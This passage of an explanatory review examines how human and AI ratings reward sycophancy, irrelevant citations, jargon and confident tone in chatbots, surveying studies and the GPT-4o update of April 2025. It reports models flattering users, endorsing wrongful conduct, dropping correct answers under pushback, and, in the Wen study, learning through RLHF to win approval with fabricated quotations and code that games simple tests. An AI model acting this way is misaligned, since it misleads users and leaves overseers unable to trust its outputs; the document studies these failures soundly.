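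One flaw is that Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the two sets may also differ in warmth, assertiveness or length. They acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. They also used equal numbers of both kinds of answer, so it remains unclear how often the model would agree without being told to, which affects how much agreement there is to amplify. Companies often use larger, private reward models, whose gaps may be different.

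In their theory, Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data and a chatbot flexible enough to reach the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and can exaggerate raters' tastes, and real training usually stops short of the optimum. The predicted direction of a change is therefore more trustworthy than its predicted size, and the 46% in the worked example is best read as an illustration of how a small preference grows.

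### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer an agreeable answer to a true one. Raters may find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and prefer the answer that confirms it.

If raters often favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, it matters who does the rating. Someone who asks whether muscle turns into fat, and believes that it does, rates the answer with that belief in mind. A paid rater may know that it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that chatbots become more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do.

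They have not tested this conjecture. A direct test would have users and strangers compare the same pairs of answers, train a reward model on each set of choices, and measure both gaps. The conjecture is plausible and may extend to praise, since a compliment on a poem pleases the poet more than a stranger hired to rate it. If it is right, thumbs-up ratings from users are riskier than paid ratings. But users know things about their own situation that strangers don't, and discarding their ratings would lose that information.

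### Penalizing agreement

If a score overvalues agreement, a developer can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that would stop training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. Among all chatbots that agree with users' mistakes no more often than the starting model does, they identified the one closest to the chatbot that ordinary training would produce. To obtain it, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The penalty is

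ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers) / β

or zero if this comes out negative. In the worked example, the ratio is 7.6 and the pressure is 5, so the penalty is 0.405, which is exactly the reward gap. A cue that began in 10% of answers would stay at 10%. The correction leaves the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers, and among the correcting ones, as ordinary training would have set them, so the chatbot would still learn to prefer clear answers to muddled ones.

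It is difficult to know when to apply the penalty. A developer needs a detector that recognizes agreement, and also has to know that the user is wrong. Users often only hint at what they believe, and a carefully selective answer can endorse a view without stating it. If the detector misses such answers, training will favour them, because they earn the higher score without the penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so developers would probably use one average penalty, which would be too large in some cases and too small in others.

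Even a perfect penalty of this size would only keep sycophancy at the starting model's level, which may already be too high. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Soubki and colleagues also suggest penalizing unwanted traits but did not test the idea. For cues other than agreement, a crude detector could do harm. For example, a penalty on all citations would discourage accurate citations as well as decorative ones.

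### Giving less weight to biased judgments

Horter and colleagues intervene earlier, when the reward model is still learning from raters' choices. Standard training treats every comparison as equally reliable. In their method, a language model estimates the probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula converts the estimate into a weight between 0 and 1. In the main experiment, an estimate of 20% gave a weight of nearly 1, and an estimate of 60% gave a weight of nearly 0. The training program multiplies the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses by this weight, so a choice judged very likely to be biased has almost no effect on the reward model.

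The judge has to consider the rater's choice as well as the question, because a rater who resists a tempting wrong answer provides unusually useful information. A method that discounted every tempting question would lose that information. When the researchers tested weights that depended only on the question, using a smaller set of questions, the benefit disappeared. The model gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when the weights depended on the answer the rater chose.

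When the labels favoured the biased answer three to one, the model trained with the full method gave unbiased answers 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with fixed weights. Even when the labels favoured the biased answer five to one, the rate was 53.5%. The model's score on a test of general truthfulness did not fall significantly.

These gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. On the four types where it was little better than chance, the improvement was at most one percentage point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its judgments on those types.

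It is harder to say how well this would work for flattery or a confident tone. The test questions had an answer that the researchers could treat as unbiased, but people can reasonably disagree about how much praise a short story deserves. The judge may also be swayed by the same cues as the raters. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the method lets a language model overrule what people say they prefer. A rater who picks the gentler of two answers to a frightened patient may have been swayed by its tone, or may have judged correctly that the patient needed gentleness.

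## Flattery and agreement

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for at least three behaviours. A chatbot may agree with a false belief, such as the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It may approve of the user's conduct, for instance by telling someone who read a partner's private messages that they did nothing wrong. Or it may praise the user's work, calling a dull poem moving. Agreement on facts is the easiest to study because researchers can compare the chatbot's answer with the correct one. But training has affected the three behaviours differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

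### What raters reward

In a large dataset published by Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would pick an answer, holding the others equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although raters also favored more truthful answers.

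No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. A lead of that size, 56% to 44%, would be hard to detect in a handful of comparisons, but it would raise the odds of agreement about 3.3-fold in the formula for RLHF at a pressure of 5.

Some of this taste for agreement is harmless, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to sort users' claims into valid, invalid, contested and other categories, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5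 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This variation fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, but it doesn't confirm it, because the three projects also differed in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

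Raters can also favour a sycophantic answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and produced a persuasive answer endorsing each one, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access compared these with answers that corrected the misconception and explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the answers were not flattering them. Some of the reward for agreeing with false beliefs may therefore come from raters not knowing the facts rather than from their enjoying flattery, and better-informed raters would reduce that part.

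The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, scored a persuasive falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

Premise 2 therefore holds for agreement, but only weakly on average and not in every dataset. AI judges can also favor agreement, particularly if their instructions stress supportiveness.

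### Sycophancy before and after preference training

The idea that preference training produces sycophancy goes back at least to 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of imaginary users, including their political or philosophical views, then asked a question such users would have an opinion on. The models tended to choose the answer the user would have chosen, and larger models did so more. Models without preference training also showed this tendency.

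Sharma and colleagues then tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy in more realistic tasks. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on the same poems, arguments and mathematical solutions if the user claimed to like them or to have written them.

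All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but this doesn't prove that the feedback made them sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this by measuring sycophancy in Claude 2 at several points during its reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model more often gave biased feedback on arguments and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Both kinds of sycophancy were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

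Best-of-N selection gave a different result. The researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3. With more responses to choose from, the chosen one was less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about poets. Optimizing against the same reward model could therefore increase or reduce the repetition of users' mistakes about poets, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimization.

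The best check on premise 4 is a comparison that came close to removing the preference for sycophancy. The researchers added an explicit request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Selecting answers with the ordinary reward model consistently led to more sycophancy than selecting with this altered version. The ordinary model therefore let through more sycophancy than necessary, even in cases where selecting with it reduced sycophancy overall.

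Later work attributes much of the sycophancy to earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The second repeated the Perez test of agreement with users' opinions, on which a neutral model would score 50%. The third measured social sycophancy, which includes validating users' feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting the user's account of a situation. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after each stage. "Imitation" is the stage in which a model learns to copy example answers.

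| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
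| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The untuned text predictors were the most sycophantic on facts. On opinions and social questions, most of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 echoed opinions, came during a final stage that rewarded checkable answers and did not depend on anyone's approval.

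Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished siding with the user from not doing so, and confirmed that strengthening it generally made the model more sycophantic. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the pattern. In every model family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from the imitation stage. The models had also seen between 7 and 43 times as many examples during imitation as during preference training. These results suggest that the sycophancy came from the imitation stage, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved it, because they did not retrain a model without the suspect datasets.

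Preference training may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did, so the comparisons favoured sycophancy. Much of the imitation data came from larger commercial chatbots that had been through preference training themselves, so a small model could learn to imitate flattery that another company's chatbot had learned from raters. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the companies keep their training methods private.

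These results make premise 3 the most secure of the five. Sycophancy is common enough before preference training for even a modest reward gap to reinforce it. Premise 4 holds in some cases, and biased feedback on users' arguments is among the clearer ones. But preference training probably didn't cause most of the sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues studied.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

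The best-known case of a chatbot becoming more flattering began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company published two accounts of what followed, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed. OpenAI trained its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and more recent data.

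Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The update did well on the tests it was given, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user ratings, and later called that the wrong decision.

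By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* adds that the company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities.

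The episode is good evidence that a company can end up with a flattering chatbot without wanting one. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. The cause of the flattery is less certain. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but it had made and reversed several changes at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have had to train another copy with every change except that one. Neither account includes such a comparison, or figures for how often the model flattered people before and after the update.

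OpenAI launched this version partly because users in the trial liked it, so user approval helped to select a sycophantic model, whatever had made it sycophantic.

The public backlash also suggests that flattery may stop winning approval once it is blatant enough, although the trial ratings had been good. A person who rates one answer sees one compliment, and may only later notice that every idea gets the same one. If so, people rating single answers would mark down clumsy flattery but not flattery that becomes tiresome through repetition. They might even favour praise subtle enough to pass for an honest opinion.

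### Approval of the user's conduct

The most extensive evidence on how sycophancy affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. In one case, a user had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. People on Reddit said the user should have taken the rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

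The paper's summary states that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure is in percentage points, and the relative difference is much larger. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying rates for about 3,000 requests for everyday advice. Among answers that took a clear position, human advisers approved in 39% and the models in 77% to 94%. The models' average works out to about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it.

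The 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results from three dissimilar datasets. The 51 comes from Reddit posts that the researchers selected because the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate of clearing the writer was zero. The models cleared the writer in 51% of these posts. The 47 is the percentage of statements about harmful or dishonest actions that the models approved, with no human answers for comparison.

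The rates for everyday advice also leave out most of the answers. The researchers counted only explicit approval or disapproval, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. This excluded 68% of the human answers and 57% to 86% of the models' answers, depending on the model. As a share of all answers, explicit approval averages about 25% for the models and 12% for humans, so the gap shrinks to 13 points, but the models still approve about twice as often. Two of the 11 models are at about the human level.

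The Reddit result is harder to interpret because the models had to answer that the writer either was or wasn't in the wrong, so random guessing would have cleared the writer about half the time. A stricter test presents the same dispute from each side in turn and counts the model as sycophantic if it clears both people. Yang and colleagues used a dataset that includes such pairs.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases.

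People who received approval became surer that they were right than people who received disapproval, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

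They also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust, and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. This supports premise 1, since in the imagined disputes people preferred the reply that contradicted the community's verdict. It also shows why optimizing for either approval or engagement could favour sycophancy, although the researchers did not check whether participants actually used the chatbot again.

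The support for premise 5 is strongest in the imagined disputes, which had an outside verdict. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. But the researchers randomly assigned people to the two chatbots, so the two groups should have been equally at fault on average. If one group feels a full point more justified than the other, the chatbot's stance has changed people's judgments regardless of the merits of their case. The experiment can't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

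Some of the difference could also have come from the disapproving chatbot, which was instructed to call the user's behaviour morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval. The approving chatbot was realistic, though. In the preprint, they report that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the participants' conversations without special instructions, approved of users' actions about as often as it did.

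### Whether people want support

A person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may want comfort rather than a judgment about who was right. If so, the person might choose approval on reflection, and premise 5 would fail. This objection has some merit, especially for people who blame themselves too much. We can't learn how chatbots treat such people from Cheng and colleagues' Reddit posts, because the researchers selected only posts whose writers the community had found at fault.

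But a chatbot could comfort users and still tell them that they owe someone an apology. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied both the verdict and the style of the replies, which sounded either warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while style made no significant difference to either.

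Participants didn't seem to think the approving chatbot was just taking their side. They called it objective or unbiased in 7% of their written impressions, about as often as others said this of the disapproving one (8%). In another experiment, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in the reply but didn't protect them from its influence.

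It is still unknown whether people would reject the approval on reflection. Researchers could test this directly by asking people beforehand whether they want support or an honest opinion, then asking them weeks later whether the advice served them well.

### Memory and user profiles

Many chatbots now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. A chatbot that remembers someone's job, faith and politics can tailor its help, but can also infer what the person would like to hear. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said the company had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that models agreed with users more when given access to memory profiles.

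Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models with about 3,300 messages, each written for an imaginary user with a detailed background. The messages invited agreement with claims that needed correction or caution, and a language model judged whether each reply agreed inappropriately. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

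A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase didn't come merely from having a profile in the prompt. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Conversations with personal content raised it by about two points, even when they came from a different imaginary user. The effect of the profile weakened when a long conversation separated it from the message. The effect may be smaller or larger with real memory systems, because stored memories tend to be patchier than these profiles.

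Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. This resembles targeting, since the models were least likely to correct the people who were least likely to seek a correction. But the researchers didn't test the models before preference training, so the pattern may come from human writing, in which people also tend to avoid arguing with the stubborn. Williams and colleagues found with simulated users that training on feedback can produce targeting too.

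### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Most of these measurements involve models that companies have since replaced, and developers have had strong reasons to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode. Tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, published in October 2026, include GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are more recent than the models in the other studies but no longer the newest. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, with some Claude models near the low end. Training on human preferences therefore does not make inappropriate agreement unavoidable, at least for single messages of this kind.

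Newer models aren't always less sycophantic, though. In the everyday advice that Cheng and colleagues studied, GPT-5 approved of the user's actions in 90.9% of the answers that took a clear position, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 also took a clear position about twice as often, so it explicitly approved in about 39% of all its answers, compared with about 19% for GPT-4o.

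## Citations, jargon and confident tone as authority cues

Besides flattering users by telling them they are right, a chatbot can win their approval with citations, technical terms and firm statements that make its own answers seem right. These authority cues are harder to assess than flattery because they often accompany good answers. To show that training rewards the appearance of expertise, researchers have to find answers that seem expert but aren't. Citations are the easiest cue to start with because anyone can open the cited page and check whether it supports the claim.

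### Votes for answers with more citations

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people put questions to two anonymous chatbots at a time and voted for the better answer. Most of the chatbots on the site could search the web. In seven weeks they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes.

The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to find out what the voters rewarded. Each feature's coefficient is how much it adds to an answer's log-odds of winning when that answer leads the other by one unit on a normalized scale. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer with a one-unit lead in citations would beat an otherwise equal one about 55% of the time.

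For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters gave almost as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, and others to pages that differed subtly from the claim, which a voter would have noticed only by reading them. Training on such votes would teach a chatbot to add more citations, even irrelevant ones.

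These are correlations, though, and another factor may partly explain them. Systems that retrieved more web pages also cited more sources. One system won 63.9% of its contests with a large search setting and 57.6% with a medium one, perhaps because the fuller search improved its answers. If the language model misclassified some citations, those errors would also have made the two coefficients look more similar than they were.

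Models that reasoned at length before answering cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't, yet they generally did better, so voters were not simply counting links. Voters also didn't favour traditional authorities. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, while answers that cited programming sites, blogs or social media did slightly better. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date.

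### Researchers as voters

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training in the task. Their votes followed a very different pattern, with a coefficient of only 0.039 for the number of citations. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by almost the same amount (−0.154). Part of that penalty may come from the contradicting citations, which Miroyan and colleagues counted separately.

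Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and 169 from a smaller project, ResearchQA. Voters in both projects could consult the cited sources. The researchers separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. They also controlled for the length of the answers and how much content each had that the other lacked. In the larger dataset, they controlled for which models wrote the answers too.

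An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if it was one standard deviation ahead in diversity, and 3.5 points less likely if it was one standard deviation ahead in the number of citations. The effects in the ResearchQA votes were in the same directions, at 11.7 and −6.5 points. ResearchQA voters also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

Researchers preferred fewer citations in this analysis, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient in largely the same votes. The extra controls probably explain the difference. Suppose one answer cites four papers once each, and another cites the same four papers three times each. Their diversity is equal, but the second has 12 citations instead of four. The negative effect applies to this kind of repetition, so voters may have disliked the clutter rather than the evidence. An answer that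 cites eight papers once each gains on diversity and loses on number, so the two effects partly cancel out.

### Who should rate cited answers

Several things could explain the contrast between the two websites. The researchers knew their subjects, had training and could look at the papers, so they were better placed to notice when a source didn't fit. The competing chatbots on SciArena also worked from the same retrieved papers, and the organizers removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points, so fewer superficial differences could influence a vote. Voters on both websites asked their own questions, so the contrast probably isn't due to people being worse judges of answers to their own questions, which is what Shapira and colleagues suspect in the case of agreement.

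We don't know which of the remaining differences matters most. If it is expertise, developers need specialists, who are expensive. If access to the sources is enough, developers could show ordinary raters the relevant passage beside each citation. Hou and colleagues recommend such tools, along with written criteria for judging citations, because even experts can fall back on a quick impression. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment, showing the same answers to experts and non-experts, with and without the passages, and comparing how much credit each group gives to irrelevant citations.

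For now, premise 2 holds for decorative citations when the general public votes, but it seems to fail when the voters are researchers with the papers at hand. A company that trains a chatbot on the public's votes takes a risk that it could reduce by choosing different raters.

Replacing people with AI judges would not necessarily help. Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. On the larger dataset, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. On ResearchQA, they didn't penalise mismatched references as strongly as the voters had.

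The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. When they shuffled the words in titles or changed the years, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they swapped the web addresses so that titles no longer led to the right pages, the preference fell by only 2 to 4 points. A judge that can't open links can assess little more than a reference's appearance. The judges also penalized wrong years in the past more than years in the future, although a future date is more obviously fake.

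### Jargon and the biases of the scorer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested premise 2 more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by making pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A vague answer here touches on many points without saying anything specific about them.

For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, rather than one version and the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. In one example, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version says that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers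 compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

People preferred the technical version in only 20.9% of pairs, whereas the reward models preferred it in 47.5%. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. If people and reward models had chosen independently at those two rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the jargon pairs. The reward models' choices therefore gave no useful indication of which technical answers people would like.

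Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so on average people slightly disliked these features while the reward models clearly favoured them.

This difference needs explaining because the reward models learned from human choices. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data and found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers may come with real knowledge, which people may have been rewarding. The reward models could then have learned to score the terms highly even when the knowledge was missing.

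If a chatbot learned to use more jargon from such a reward model, it would be exploiting the reward model's bias rather than a human one. Premise 1 would fail, because the people in this experiment were not impressed by it. The developer would have to fix the reward model, since training raters to resist jargon would achieve little if they already do.

But these reward models scored the technical version higher slightly less than half of the time, so they may only have failed to penalize jargon as people did. That doesn't show that training a chatbot on them would fill its answers with jargon, which also depends on how far apart the two versions' scores are. And people saw the two versions side by side, while a user who sees only the technical one may take its jargon for expertise.

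The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less for the reward models. A company that replaced its human raters with AI judges might therefore end up with a more flattering chatbot.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove these biases by retraining the reward models on new examples. For each feature, they took comparisons in which neither answer had it and had a language model add it to the answer that people had rejected. The reward models then learned to score the preferred answer above the altered one. This took only 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature. The table shows the changes after retraining, in percentage points. "Mismatch" is the share of pairs on which the reward models and the human majority disagreed.

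| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it | Change in mismatch | 95% interval for the change in mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method clearly reduced mismatch for vagueness and jargon, but the other three changes could easily be due to chance. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed, so the method doesn't seem to have made the models worse at other judgments.

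The reward models already chose sycophancy and list formatting no more often than people did, and the counterexamples made them choose these features even less often. This may be why the results for both features got slightly worse. A developer should therefore compare a reward model's choices with people's before correcting it. However, people's choices are a poor standard for a cue that misleads people. If raters had liked decorative citations, making the model agree with them more closely would have preserved the problem.

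The experiment tested only the reward models. Nobody trained a chatbot on the original and repaired versions to see whether its jargon changed, a test that premise 4 would require.

### Confident tone

Unlike with jargon, there is evidence that confidence misleads people. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers from several language models, and another group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, perhaps because they take more effort to find.

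The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed. The crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, and overlooked more in assertive answers. Leaving aside refusals, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

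This supports premise 1 for confident tone, since the tone affected how people judged the facts and not just how much they enjoyed the answer. Premise 2 is less certain. Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68), but good answers may also strike people as more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues also offered preliminary evidence on premise 4. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when their answers had the same quality rating. The two models differed in size, data and much else, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does show that a model can earn good ratings with a more modest tone.

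### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If raters trust confident answers and miss the errors in them, training a chatbot on their approval could make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check the answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which included running it on their own tests if they wished. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

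The researchers trained the reading model with two different scores, one from a reward model that had learned from human judgments of similar arguments and the other from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. The researchers meant this rule to imitate the evaluators, who usually wrote only two or three easy tests. Whether a program passed predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

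Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

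The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's.

The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with a quotation that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The quotation named several researchers and gave precise sums of money, and the evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the "statement and statistics". These details acted as an authority cue, even though the evaluator could have checked the quotation against the passage.

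The trained model's programs misled people in another way, by being harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' quick tests. This exploits people's limited ability to check code under time pressure, which has little to do with deference to authority. We therefore can't tell from the overall figures how much of the effect came from authority cues.

### The comparison run

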